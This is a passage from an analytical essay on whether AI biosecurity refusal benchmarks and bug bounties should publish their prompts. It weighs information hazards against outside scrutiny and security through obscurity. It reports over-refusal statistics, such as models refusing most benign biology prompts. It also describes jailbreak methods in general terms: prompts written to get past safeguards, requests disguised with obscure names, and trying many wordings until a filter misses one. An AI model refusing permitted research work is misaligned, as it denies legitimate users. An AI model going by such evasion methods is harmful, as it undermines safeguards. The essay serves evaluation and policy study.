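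Concern about cheating would again explain more of the secrecy. A developer who knew which tasks were Routine and which were Red-Team could train a model to accept the first group and refuse the second without teaching it to recognise hazards. Publishing only the Routine tasks would cause the same problem, since a model could learn to accept those and treat everything else as potentially hazardous. This is a good reason for secrecy, but Wintermute and colleagues don't give it. If they had, readers would know that the Routine tasks need not be dangerous to be restricted.

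The restriction also makes the main finding harder to assess. Refusing more Routine tasks than Red-Team ones is a serious fault only if the Routine tasks deserve answers and the Red-Team tasks don't. Wintermute and colleagues say that the Routine tasks aren't perfectly safe and that developers may reasonably set different thresholds. Another biologist can't judge from two examples which category the other 105 tasks belong in. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* invites readers to explore results and records of the agents' work online, which could help. But a complete record includes the task, so publishing one for a restricted task would undo the restriction.

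Readers therefore have to trust organisations that have an interest in the results. LatchBio's *Latch Biosecurity* advertises audits and adversarial testing of AI models, and a private test is worth more to such a business than a public one. In a later post, LatchBio ranked xAI's Grok 4.6 above every other model it had tested, using a weighted sum of Red-Team tasks refused and Routine tasks completed. Grok 4.6 was also the only model to score above 50% on both measures. The post describes some ways the tasks conceal their hazards, but readers can't check the ranking against the tasks.

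SecureBio has financial ties to the industry as well. Several AI firms helped pay for BioTIER's development, although Marshall and colleagues say funders had no role in the prompts, the analysis or the manuscript. SecureBio also says it asks firms to cover the costs of some assessments. None of this is evidence that either organisation favoured a client, but it makes outside checks more important. BioTIER's terms are better for such checks because SecureBio says who can apply for the prompts and where to write, whereas Wintermute and colleagues say only that access is restricted.

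## Biology refusal prompts published in full

Like BioTIER, RefusalBench measures how often models refuse requests about biology, but its 141 main prompts are public. Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence released it in May 2026. They were mainly worried about over-refusal, because scientists have begun to let language models run protein-design software through a long series of steps, and a single refusal stops the whole series.

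Unlike BioTIER's specialists, Weidener and colleagues built their prompts from public databases using fixed rules, which affects how much the prompts can reveal.

### One task, three targets

The prompts come in 47 groups of three. Within a group, the task stays the same and the target, usually a protein, changes. The rules put each target in one of three tiers:

- Benign: a human protein from Open Targets, a database of possible drug targets, with no biosecurity flag.
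- Borderline: a protein from an organism that laboratories handle at biosafety level 3, the second highest, or that the World Health Organization calls a priority pathogen.
- Dual-use: a protein from an organism that is on the Select Agent list or needs biosafety level 4, or a protein that the UniProt database labels as a toxin.

The prompts cover eight kinds of task, such as predicting a protein's structure or designing an enzyme. One, writing scripts to analyse data, is a control task that a well-tuned model should hardly ever refuse.

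A baking version of the test might start from a public catalogue that labels loaves as ordinary, regional specialities or trade secrets. The test would ask a chatbot to design a tin for a white loaf, then a regional rye, then a trade-secret sourdough. If the chatbot helps with the white loaf but refuses the sourdough, the loaf must be the reason, because nothing else in the request changed.

Weidener and colleagues checked that the RefusalBench prompts in the three tiers were of similar length and that no technical term appeared in only one tier. But the wording varies slightly between versions in the sample group they print, so some differences in refusal could come from the phrasing.

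### What a reader could have worked out alone

An expert's question about a particular step in a procedure is informative because the expert chose to ask about that step. Prompts like those in RefusalBench involve no such choice. A template produces the same request for any database entry with a given label, and the label is already in the database. Someone with the databases, the rules and the templates could regenerate such prompts without knowing what a specialist finds difficult.

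Weidener and colleagues still had to choose the eight kinds of task and their wording. They also chose among the many proteins that qualify for each tier, but they don't explain how in their account of the method. The dual-use prompts could also create an attention hazard, since they pair modern design software with a dangerous organism, and some readers may never have connected the two. But readers can't learn from any of these choices where an attempt is likely to fail.

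The release may include the models' answers as well as the prompts, because Weidener and colleagues say other researchers can recheck the grading against the stored responses. Several models answered nearly all the dual-use prompts in full. These models are freely available, so their stored answers would give users little they couldn't already get, but the release would no longer consist of questions alone.

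Building prompts by rule also limits what the test can measure. A model could get a perfect score by checking whether the target is on an official list, without understanding the request. RefusalBench therefore can't show how a model would respond to a specialist who describes a failed experiment and asks for help.

### Scores from 0.1% to 94.6%

Weidener and colleagues ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models, and three other models classified each response as a refusal or not. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 94.6%. The table shows eight of the 19 models.

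| Model | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | All prompts refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 75.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 0.132 |
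| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | −0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.004 |

Youden's J, which comes from medical testing, measures how well a model tells the tiers apart:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

Grok 4.20 has the best score of the 19 models, 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Kimi K2.6 refused the most prompts but scored only 0.038, because it refused harmless requests almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 ranks seventh by overall refusal rate.

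J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as a success, which is questionable because these prompts describe legitimate research. A company developing a drug against a dangerous pathogen might send very similar ones. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether refusals in the upper two tiers were justified without asking independent experts. J also counts a hedged, partly helpful answer as a failure to refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave such answers to 64.3% of the dual-use prompts, and nobody has graded how useful they were.

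A smaller experiment with 36 of the prompts shows that some models can easily be made to refuse. Amazon's Nova Pro refused almost nothing under the standard instructions. When Weidener and colleagues told it to decline anything that could plausibly help someone make a harmful biological agent, and to refuse if in doubt, it refused in 86.7% of trials. A third of the trials used benign prompts, so even if it refused every borderline and dual-use prompt, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones. A sentence of instructions therefore made the model refuse without making it distinguish between requests. If public prompts are especially useful for training, the useful ones are probably groups like these, which pair a dangerous request with a harmless one in nearly the same words.

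Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, refusals of benign prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6%, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression. Because the prompts are published, Anthropic and any biologist who doubts that conclusion can read the benign ones and decide whether a model should answer them, which readers of BioSecBench-Refusal can't do.

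Developers could train on the public prompts, but because the test is built by rule, anyone can generate new prompts from other proteins in the same databases. The new prompts would expose such training in the same way as the prompts that SecureBio holds back from BioTIER.

### Fifteen prompts held back

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that any well-adjusted model should refuse. Each prompt had to meet five criteria. It had to concern a target already considered high-risk, ask outright for help in increasing a harmful property, and request a procedure, not just an explanation. It could not mention any defensive or medical purpose. It also had to be specific enough for independent reviewers to agree that a model should refuse.

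Seven of the 19 models refused these prompts in all 75 trials. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once.

Weidener and colleagues withhold the text of the 15 prompts under what they call a "responsible-disclosure policy", but publish the criteria, the database records behind each prompt and every model's results. They also publish a hash of each prompt, a short code computed from the text, so that a researcher who gets a copy through "approved channels" can confirm it is genuine. They don't discuss whether releasing the other 141 prompts could do harm.

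They therefore consider some questions too sensitive to publish even without answers. Yet the withheld prompts draw on the same database records as the public dual-use ones, and by their own account the rest of the text is generic and adds no biological detail. The 15 withheld prompts differ in having an openly harmful aim. That makes them more alarming to read, but someone who already has the aim learns little from seeing it written down. Withholding them is still a sensible precaution, since they are a small part of the test and a request for a specific harmful change might give a reader an idea.

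The secrecy affects the scores the public sees. Weidener and colleagues' online leaderboard calculates J with the 15 withheld prompts in place of the dual-use ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.92 on this version instead of 0.13, because it recognises openly harmful requests but answers most of the dual-use ones at least in part. Outsiders can reproduce the paper's version from the public prompts, but can check only the benign half of the leaderboard's.

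### FORTRESS and its grading questions

Prompts built from rules are easier to justify publishing than prompts that people write to be as effective as possible. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) released 500 such hand-written prompts in June 2025. The test comes from Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Of the 500 prompts, 180 are about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, including 30 about biological weapons. The other 320 concern political violence, terrorism and crime.

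The prompt writers were experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In March and April 2025 they tried various tricks on leading models, then wrote prompts designed to get past the models' safeguards. Another expert reviewed each prompt. The writers were mostly experts in manipulating models, and Knight and colleagues say they lacked the deep subject knowledge of real malicious actors, so their prompts probably reveal less about laboratory bottlenecks than prompts written by a virologist would.

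The prompts reveal ways of getting past safeguards, as the disguised tasks in BioSecBench-Refusal do. This information may lose its value sooner than knowledge of biology, because developers can train new models against a published trick, whereas a difficult step in an experiment stays difficult. But the open-weight models of 2025 are still available, and later training won't change the copies people have already downloaded.

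The public set also has 500 harmless counterparts and, for each dangerous prompt, a rubric of four to seven yes-or-no questions about the response. The rubrics check whether a response contains practical help beyond what is easy to find elsewhere. Writing these questions requires deciding what that help would consist of, so FORTRESS in effect includes an answer key.

In the baking example, a rubric might include the question "Does the response give a water temperature?" A reader would learn that temperature matters, but not the right temperature. If 20 conditions could affect the dough and the rubric covers the five that do, it picks out one of 15,504 possible sets of five, which is about 13.9 bits of information. That is more than three times the information in the question about step 7. Many real rubric questions reveal much less, such as whether a response encourages a crime. Still, a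 publisher who has decided that the prompts are safe needs to review the rubrics separately.

Knight and colleagues admit in their ethics statement that the dataset may help people misuse models. They justify releasing it on the grounds that full disclosure helps others improve safeguards, that they weighed this benefit against the risk, and that they first gave their findings and data to the affected developers. They used only unclassified information.

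Telling developers in advance works well against the danger of publishing tricks, because a company can act on the warning. It doesn't address any hazardous knowledge in the prompts and rubrics, which no developer can patch. Knight and colleagues don't show how they weighed the benefits against the risks, and they don't treat biology separately from fraud. They could have held back the 30 biological prompts and still published 94% of the set. But most models did badly on biology, so those 30 may have been among the most useful to other developers.

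Knight and colleagues kept another set of prompts private. The stated reason, to keep the questions out of models' training data, is unrelated to hazard. Scale AI puts the total at more than 1,010 prompts, so roughly half are not public.

Other researchers have used the public half. Inspect Evals' *FORTRESS* page, on a UK government site, provides a version of the test that anyone can run on a model with a few commands. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) reuses the 180 weapons prompts and their harmless counterparts. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) extends the approach to 1,235 tasks in English and Korean, with American and Korean settings, to test whether safeguards depend on language and culture.

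These projects show that publishing the prompts saves other researchers work, but not that it made any model safer. An application process might have served most of the projects just as well.

### SoSBench and its research licence

*SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has 3,000 prompts, 500 for each of six sciences including biology. Experts collected terms for hazardous things from official regulations, then added other names from public databases. Jiang and colleagues put the terms into request templates, some from an earlier public test and some they wrote themselves with real incidents in mind.

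Jiang and colleagues then told GPT-4o-mini, a language model, to rewrite the requests so that they would look innocent to a layperson but harmful to an expert. They gave the new versions to three small models and kept only the prompts that drew a harmful response from at least one.

DeepSeek-R1 violated the study's safety policy on 84.9% of the prompts and GPT-4.1 on 50.3%. Models that other groups had specialised in a science were no safer. BioMistral, which was trained further on biomedical text, had the highest violation rate of all the models tested, at 91.5%.

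SoSBench lies between RefusalBench and BioTIER in what it could reveal. Its terms come from public lists and a model generated the variations, so the prompts contain little laboratory experience. But Jiang and colleagues selected prompts that work, at least on weakly protected models, and many of them combine an obscure name with harmless-looking wording. A reader could learn to disguise requests this way even if every fact in the prompts is already public.

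In their ethical statement, Jiang and colleagues say the SoSBench prompts contain no more harmful detail than the public already has. Even so, they say they release the full set only to verified researchers, who must log in and accept a licence. Elsewhere in the paper, they call SoSBench open-source and mark its access as open in a comparison with other tests. If the ethical statement is accurate, SoSBench is restricted rather than published in full.

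The licence may not restrict much in practice. Jiang and colleagues explain every step of their method and print the instructions they gave to GPT-4o-mini, so a capable programmer could produce a similar collection. This suggests that the individual prompts, like those in RefusalBench, have little secret content to protect. The licence mainly deters casual copying, as with Young and Moody's prompt bank.

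### No reported misuse

The papers and web pages for RefusalBench, FORTRESS and SoSBench mention no objection to the releases and no case of anyone misusing the prompts. They also don't describe any effort to look for misuse.

The absence of objections may mean that biosecurity specialists read the prompts and found nothing to worry about, or that they did not read them. FORTRESS covers many subjects and has only 30 biological prompts, so a virologist could easily have missed it.

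As with the official lists, the absence of known misuse is weak evidence. Someone who pastes a public prompt into a model on their own computer leaves no record that others can check. A company might notice the same prompt on its servers, but it would struggle to tell an attacker from the many researchers running the test, and it might not publish what it found.

Suppose that cases of misuse of a prompt set occur independently at a steady average rate, and that one in ten becomes public. FORTRESS has been available for about 16 months. If there were one case a year on average, the chance of having heard of none by now would be about 88%, and with 20 a year it would be about 7%. The lack of reported cases is therefore evidence only against frequent misuse, and only if one case in ten would become public. It is even weaker evidence about RefusalBench, which has been public for only five months.

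AI companies could improve on this evidence by searching their logs for exact copies of the public prompts, since the wording is fixed, and looking at what else the same users asked. A researcher would usually send the whole set in order, while someone seeking help would be more likely to send a few related prompts and then follow up on the answers. The search would miss people who reworded the prompts or ran their own models, but it would at least provide a count.

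## Redacted prompts, sample questions and bug bounties

A developer can share part of a prompt set or limit who sees it. Researchers have cut words out of prompts, released only the milder prompts, or shown the questions to selected people who promised not to repeat them. How well these compromises work depends on which part of the prompt is sensitive and whether anyone can enforce the promise.

### Redactions in Deep Ignorance

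O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model is safer if it never learns dangerous biology. They filtered text about dual-use biology out of the training data and trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them this material, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood. They published the work at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026 and released the models and code.

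In an appendix, they print the instructions they gave to other language models during the project, but they removed wording about biological threats "in an abundance of caution".

Some of the redactions removed sample biology passages. O'Brien and colleagues had asked a model to rewrite scientific papers so that they were false, hoping that training on false information would suppress true information, but it made little difference. For each sample, they hid the true passage and printed the false one. This fits Bostrom's definition of an information hazard, which excludes false information. But the false passages still reveal the subject and read like garbled textbook entries. The originals were probably ordinary textbook material, so hiding them probably protected very little.

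Other cuts removed the lists of topics that a model used to classify terms and documents as hazardous. These are easier to justify, because a list of what defenders look for would shorten an attacker's search. But without the lists, readers can't judge from the paper whether the filter's definition of hazardous was sensible. O'Brien and colleagues partly made up for this by printing 100 terms chosen at random from the 6,178 on the filter's blocklist. A random sample shows roughly what the filter catches without revealing which terms experts consider most important.

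They also kept their filtered training data private. Anyone who compared it with the public web text it came from could have identified the documents that the filter removed. The stricter filter removed about 35 million of the 410 million documents in the main training data. Such a large and crude selection would be much less useful to an attacker than an expert's reading list.

### Why a redacted prompt makes a poor test

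Redaction suits a paper because its readers only need to understand the method. In the baking example, an editor could print "Why does the dough collapse at [redacted]?" and hide which step fails, provided the rest of the prompt doesn't narrow down the step. If the prompt also mentions kneading and rising, the reader can still narrow it down to a few steps. The editor therefore has to check the context as well as the obviously sensitive words.

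A test is different because the model has to receive the whole prompt. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) provides some evidence that a description of a prompt is a poor substitute for the prompt itself. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, built the test over a weekend in April 2026 to check whether a model's refusals match what is happening inside it. The first version had 75 prompts, many of which described a category of request instead of making one. Google's small Gemma 2 model hedged on all 22 prompts in the most sensitive tier and refused none. DeLeeuw then tried 100 explicit requests from the same tier, and the model refused 67 and answered 33. The two sets may have differed in other ways, but a test that used only descriptions would have missed both the refusals and the answers.

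Researchers who consider their prompts hazardous may therefore prefer to withhold them entirely. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (October 2025) withheld its full prompt set to prevent misuse, even though it draws on the public FORTRESS prompts.

### A thousand questions from a language model

O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether a filtered model could use dangerous knowledge if someone gave it the relevant text. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question was supposed to be easy for an expert, hard for a non-expert, and easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it.

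Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP, but a general-purpose model wrote 1,000 questions in the same multiple-choice format from published abstracts. This suggests that specialised biology questions are no longer scarce. Keeping a set like this secret would give a developer little protection, since anyone with the abstracts and a capable model could produce another.

An expert can still add information that this method leaves out. Every answer had to be in the abstract, so the questions could cover only what scientists had published and considered worth summarising. Abstracts rarely mention the failed attempts that preceded a result. The model also wrote one question per paper, so the set doesn't show which questions matter most.

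Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions about baking, and ten of them concern steps where beginners fail. A reader who investigated the questions in random order would reach the first of those ten at about the 91st question, on average. An experienced baker could mark all ten in an afternoon. The baker's list would save the reader most of that search, even though every question on it was already available.

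Experts had also done some of the selection before the model wrote anything. The 1,000 abstracts came from the 24,453 papers that Li and colleagues collected for their unlearning experiments. According to O'Brien and colleagues, researchers must register to get this collection, although it consists of scientific papers. The restriction makes sense if the selection is more sensitive than anything in a single paper, but copyright could also explain it.

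O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data could be a major obstacle for anyone trying to restore a filtered model's knowledge. They point to the cost of WMDP and suspect that the expertise needed for a truly hazardous collection would be harder to obtain. But they acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to its danger.

Expert authorship doesn't guarantee a good test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions scores 46%, well above chance. A developer who only needs many passable exam questions might do nearly as well having a model write them. The case for hiring experts, and for protecting what they write, is stronger when the questions draw on unpublished experience.

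### A signed promise and a restrictive licence

DeLeeuw divided BioRefusalAudit's 75 prompts into three tiers. The 23 harmless prompts and the 30 dual-use ones are public under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The other 22 are in a restricted dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Users must sign an attestation to get them, tied to the Hippocratic License 3.0, which forbids uses that violate human rights. DeLeeuw added 13 optional modules to the licence, one of which bars use in weapons systems.

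DeLeeuw argues for this licence on the grounds that the usual open-source ones, such as MIT and Apache, place no enforceable limits on how people use the material. Misusing the project would break none of their terms, but it would violate the Hippocratic License and could lead to a civil lawsuit. This difference is real, but it would do little to deter the most dangerous people. Making a biological weapon is already a serious crime in many countries, and somebody prepared to risk prison for it is unlikely to worry about being sued over a dataset.

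DeLeeuw would also have to discover the misuse, identify the person and prove that the prompts played a part. Copyright, which licences normally rely on, protects a text's wording but not the facts in it. If a question revealed where an attempt fails, a reader could use that knowledge without copying a word. The signed attestation might count as a contract, but it would not bind a friend to whom the signer gave the file.

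Like the application process for Young and Moody's prompt bank, the attestation can still deter casual copying. It also gives honest institutions clear rules, but they were the least likely to misuse the prompts, and the licence may keep some of them away. Twelve of its 13 modules are general human-rights and labour-rights terms. A company whose lawyers objected to one of them could lose access for reasons unrelated to biosecurity. SecureBio's track-record requirement suits the risk better because it doesn't depend only on the applicant's word.

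It is also unclear how much the gate conceals. DeLeeuw links to a public dashboard said to show all 75 prompts, but also states that the project's public repository contains no hazardous prompt text. Both statements could be true if the dashboard shows only category descriptions for the restricted tier. If it shows the full restricted prompts, anyone can read them without completing the attestation.

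Weak access controls may be adequate for these prompts. DeLeeuw wrote them to be suitable for a university biology lecture, and used a small model with its refusals removed to generate the explicit requests in the later experiment. Neither set is likely to contain much unpublished laboratory experience. DeLeeuw's discussion of dual-use risk mainly covers misuse of the auditing tool, not what a reader could learn from the questions. The same controls would be much less adequate for BioTIER, because specialists supplied the detail.

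### OpenAI's private biology questions

OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company tested them, including with long-form questions about biological threats. The questions cover sensitive information at five stages of creating a threat, from the initial idea to release. OpenAI designed the questions and detailed grading rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous agents in national security work. An OpenAI model graded the answers, and the company checked its grading with a biosecurity expert.

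OpenAI doesn't print any of these questions, say how many there are or explain why it keeps them private. The rubrics serve as an answer key, which would be reason enough to withhold the complete test. But the Frontier Model Forum recommends showing redacted sample questions, and the rubrics would not explain why OpenAI doesn't show even one.

OpenAI says more about a second set that it made with Gryphon Scientific. These multiple-choice questions cover the same five stages and focus on places where "tacit knowledge would be a bottleneck". The answers are meant to be obscure to anyone who hasn't worked in the field or tried the procedure. OpenAI calls the set "uncontaminated" because it has not been published, so the answers are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

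That reason concerns measurement, but the case for withholding OpenAI's questions as hazardous is stronger than it is for VCT. OpenAI's questions are already organised by the stages of a dangerous project, whereas VCT's bottlenecks are in common laboratory techniques.

Every model tested on these questions scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. As with BioTIER, secrecy may therefore protect the choice of questions more than the answers.

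The secrecy also limits outside checks. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss-120b would not significantly advance what open models can do in dangerous areas of biology, because models such as DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 scored about as well on most tests. Outsiders can't repeat the whole comparison without the private questions.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review how it had simulated an attacker modifying the model, and shared unpublished details with them. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. One result was a new troubleshooting test whose answers models could not find online. SecureBio also ran its own evaluation of gpt-oss-120b. Outsiders can therefore examine a developer's work without anyone publishing the questions, though the public has to rely on the developer's account of what the reviewers said.

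### Anthropic's demonstration and OpenAI's bounties

Companies also invite outsiders to look for weaknesses in their safeguards, sometimes for a reward known as a bug bounty. Participants usually look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets a model to answer every question in a set. They have to know which questions the model should refuse, so the company must reveal at least a few.

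In February 2025, Anthropic ran a public demonstration of its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that check both prompts and answers. VentureBeat reported that the demonstration dealt with chemical weapons and had eight levels, and that Anthropic challenged the red-teaming community to beat them all by 10 February. In an earlier bounty, Anthropic had given invited participants a list of ten forbidden queries. When it opened the challenge to a wider public, Anthropic gave up most of its control over who learned the questions.

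The exposure was probably small because, like BioTIER's printed samples, eight questions reveal little about experts' priorities. The greater risk in a public demonstration is that a participant who succeeds also gets an answer.

Anthropic's next bounty, in May 2025, was by invitation only. Anthropic (2025) said this was so that it could give timely feedback on submissions. That reason concerns staff time and doesn't suggest that the company considered the earlier questions too hazardous to show. Anthropic now runs a continuing programme through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The programme's stated aims include testing how well the company detects attacks and giving people one legitimate place to report them.

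OpenAI has kept its biology bounties private from the start. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) and *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) all have the same access rules. The company invites people from a vetted list, considers other applicants, and puts all prompts, model responses, findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a continuing private programme, also under a non-disclosure agreement, and doubled the top reward.

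| Announced | Model tested | Questions | Top reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | 10, biological and chemical | $25,000 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 | 10, biological and chemical | $25,000 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 5, biological | $25,000 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 and later models | Number not stated | $50,000 |

None of the four announcements explains the secrecy. The responses and findings are worth keeping confidential whatever the questions reveal, because a correct answer about a weapon could be hazardous and a working jailbreak is dangerous until the company fixes the weakness. The reason for keeping the questions themselves secret is less obvious. OpenAI may consider them hazardous. It may also want to reuse them, since it describes the current challenge as "predefined" and plans to apply it to future models.

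OpenAI can enforce its agreement more easily than DeLeeuw can enforce a licence. It knows who the participants are, has looked at their experience and decides who gets paid. If a question leaked, OpenAI would have a limited number of suspects, most with a professional reputation to lose. The agreement can't make participants forget a question, but they were unlikely to misuse one anyway.

The agreement's main disadvantage is how much it covers. A participant who found a serious weakness that OpenAI failed to fix could not freely warn the public, and none of the announcements gives an end date for the restriction. Anthropic's open demonstration avoided part of this problem because people outside the company could see what the filters blocked.

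OpenAI could disclose more without revealing any answer or jailbreak. The GPT-5.5 bounty had five biology questions, while the previous one had ten on biology and chemistry, so some of the older questions may no longer be in use. Specialists could review any that have been retired for release. If they judged the questions too hazardous to publish, OpenAI could say so, so that other developers would know why they were withheld.

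## Is withholding prompts security through obscurity?

Organisations that keep their prompts private often give no reason, or one unrelated to danger, which invites the label "security through obscurity". Whether the label fits a prompt set depends on what the secrecy protects.

### A lock, a key and a recipe

The label "security through obscurity" goes back to a rule published in 1883 by the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about how it works except the key. Kerckhoffs's principle is practical because many people use the same cipher, so its design will leak sooner or later, and a design is slow to replace, while a key can be replaced in minutes. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and an attacker who has read the whole design still doesn't know which one to use.

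A developer breaks this rule if its refusals work only while nobody knows the test questions. Suppose the bakery trains its chatbot to refuse 500 particular questions about the secret sourdough, but the chatbot reveals the recipe when a question is worded any other way. The bakery then has to hide the list, because anyone who read it would know which wordings to avoid. This is security through obscurity, and the remedy is better training.

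But the bakery may have another reason to withhold the list. One of the questions mentions that the dough collapses at step 7, and a rival could learn this from the list even if the chatbot always refuses to answer. Keeping a fact from people who might misuse it is ordinary secrecy. Locking a recipe in a safe isn't security through obscurity, though relying on burglars not knowing the make of the safe might be, because Kerckhoffs's principle applies to the safe rather than the recipe.

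One way to identify the reason for secrecy is to ask whether it would still be needed if the model's refusals were perfect. The bakery would no longer need to hide its list to protect the chatbot, because the list couldn't help anyone get past the refusals. It would still need to hide the fact about step 7, because a rival could use that fact with the help of a library, a colleague or another model.

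BioTIER involves both kinds of secrecy. Marshall and colleagues replaced the name of one theme with a code, which hid a gap in the strictest models' refusals. That fits the charge of security through obscurity. Software researchers usually report such a gap to the company, allow time for a fix and then publish. The same routine would suit the theme name but not a question that reveals a laboratory bottleneck, because no company can fix that kind of exposure.

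### Who makes the charge

The best-documented argument about obscurity in AI concerns language models rather than prompts. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how other researchers responded with arguments from computer security.

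Rowan Zellers was on the University of Washington team that built Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that others could study the threat. He argued that attackers could easily build their own version, that defenders need to know what an attack looks like, and that security through obscurity is ineffective. Richard Socher of Salesforce compared language models to security tools that researchers must be able to examine. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two Brown University students who replicated GPT-2, criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because software researchers often wait only about one month. The Grover team itself restricted access at first. People had to ask by email for the larger models until the team released them openly several months later.

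These researchers were defending the release of whole models. The closest arguments for releasing prompt sets are milder. Knight and colleagues justify releasing FORTRESS by citing the benefits of full disclosure. Young and Moody hold that security depends on open discussion of vulnerabilities, though they restricted access to their own prompts. Both groups were explaining their own releases, not accusing biologists who withhold prompts of relying on obscurity.

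Shevlane and Dafoe reply that the slogan relies on assumptions from software that may not hold in other fields. Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because a programmer can often fix it within weeks and send the fix to users over the internet. Other kinds of knowledge may help attackers without letting defenders make a comparable fix.

### Hidden pits and hidden cameras

In *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), Peter Swire, a law professor who had worked on privacy and computer security at the White House, tries to explain why programmers distrust secrecy while soldiers depend on it. He imagines a pit covered with leaves on the path to his house. A trespasser may fall into it once, but he and anyone he warns will walk around it next time. Hidden traps don't protect software for long either, because attacks take little effort and happen often, and attackers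 share what they learn. A hidden camera can stay secret longer, because a burglar can come and go many times without discovering it.

People can find gaps in a model's refusals by trying many wordings, even without a list of prompts that work. If a filter misses 2% of the possible wordings of a forbidden request, someone who tries 100 at random has an 87% chance of finding at least one that gets through. A company can close the accounts of people who keep trying, but not if they run the model on their own computers.

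An expert's question usually stays secret even when people can test the model, because a refusal shows users that their own request was blocked, but not what a specialist would have asked instead.

However, a developer who narrows its refusals to avoid over-refusal may reveal more about what it is protecting, even if it keeps every prompt secret. If the bakery's chatbot discusses 19 of the 20 steps and refuses only to discuss step 7, a customer can find the sensitive step by asking about each one. The refusal reveals the same 4.3 bits as the expert's question. A chatbot that refused to discuss any of the steps would not reveal which one matters, but it would be useless to honest customers.

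In 2004, Swire developed these ideas into a model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises. The model has four cases, based on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

| | Little help to defenders | Much help to defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Little help to attackers | Public domain | Open source |
| Much help to attackers | Military | Information sharing |

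RefusalBench's rule-built prompts fit the open-source case, since they contain little that attackers lack and outside biologists can use them to check a developer's claims. Crude requests like those in many older sets fit the public-domain case, where another copy makes little difference. Troubleshooting questions from virologists could help attackers more. They fit the information-sharing case, which means giving them only to other developers, if those developers could use them to make their models safer. Otherwise, they fit the military-secrecy case.

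Swire's model has no numbers, so placing a prompt set in the table takes judgement. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), an otherwise admiring review, calls the model "semi-mathematical" because it ranks each factor only as high or low.

Swire thinks disclosure does more good when there are many defenders, nobody can contact only the friendly ones, and no authority can make them adopt a fix. SecureBio could contact all ten major developers of the 52 models in the BioTIER study. But anybody can modify an open-weight model, and SecureBio cannot know who is doing so, so private sharing will miss many small developers.

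When Swire posted his 2004 paper to a mailing list for security researchers, Aitel (2004) objected to its comparison with physical security, because you notice when somebody steals your chair but may not notice a hacker. His point is a reason to doubt access controls for prompt sets, since an approved user could pass on a copy and the publisher might never find out.

Another critic, Barry Fitzgerald, wrote that the free software movement demands openness only for programs that people distribute. By that standard, SecureBio needn't publish BioTIER. But Fitzgerald also argued that citizens who lack information make decisions blindly, which is a better objection to private tests. When a company tells the public that a model is safe because it passed a test, the public has an interest in knowing what questions the test included. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004)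 said that one way to frame his paper was as a question about how far Kerckhoffs's assumption applies outside cryptography.

### Who gains more from a published prompt

Shevlane and Dafoe break Swire's two variables into smaller questions. They ask whether attackers could get the knowledge without the publication, and whether they could use it. For defenders, they ask whether they could use the knowledge, and whether there is an effective fix they can afford and distribute.

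The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". For expert prompts, these attackers are partly trained people, a group that Hong and colleagues excluded from their trial of novices.

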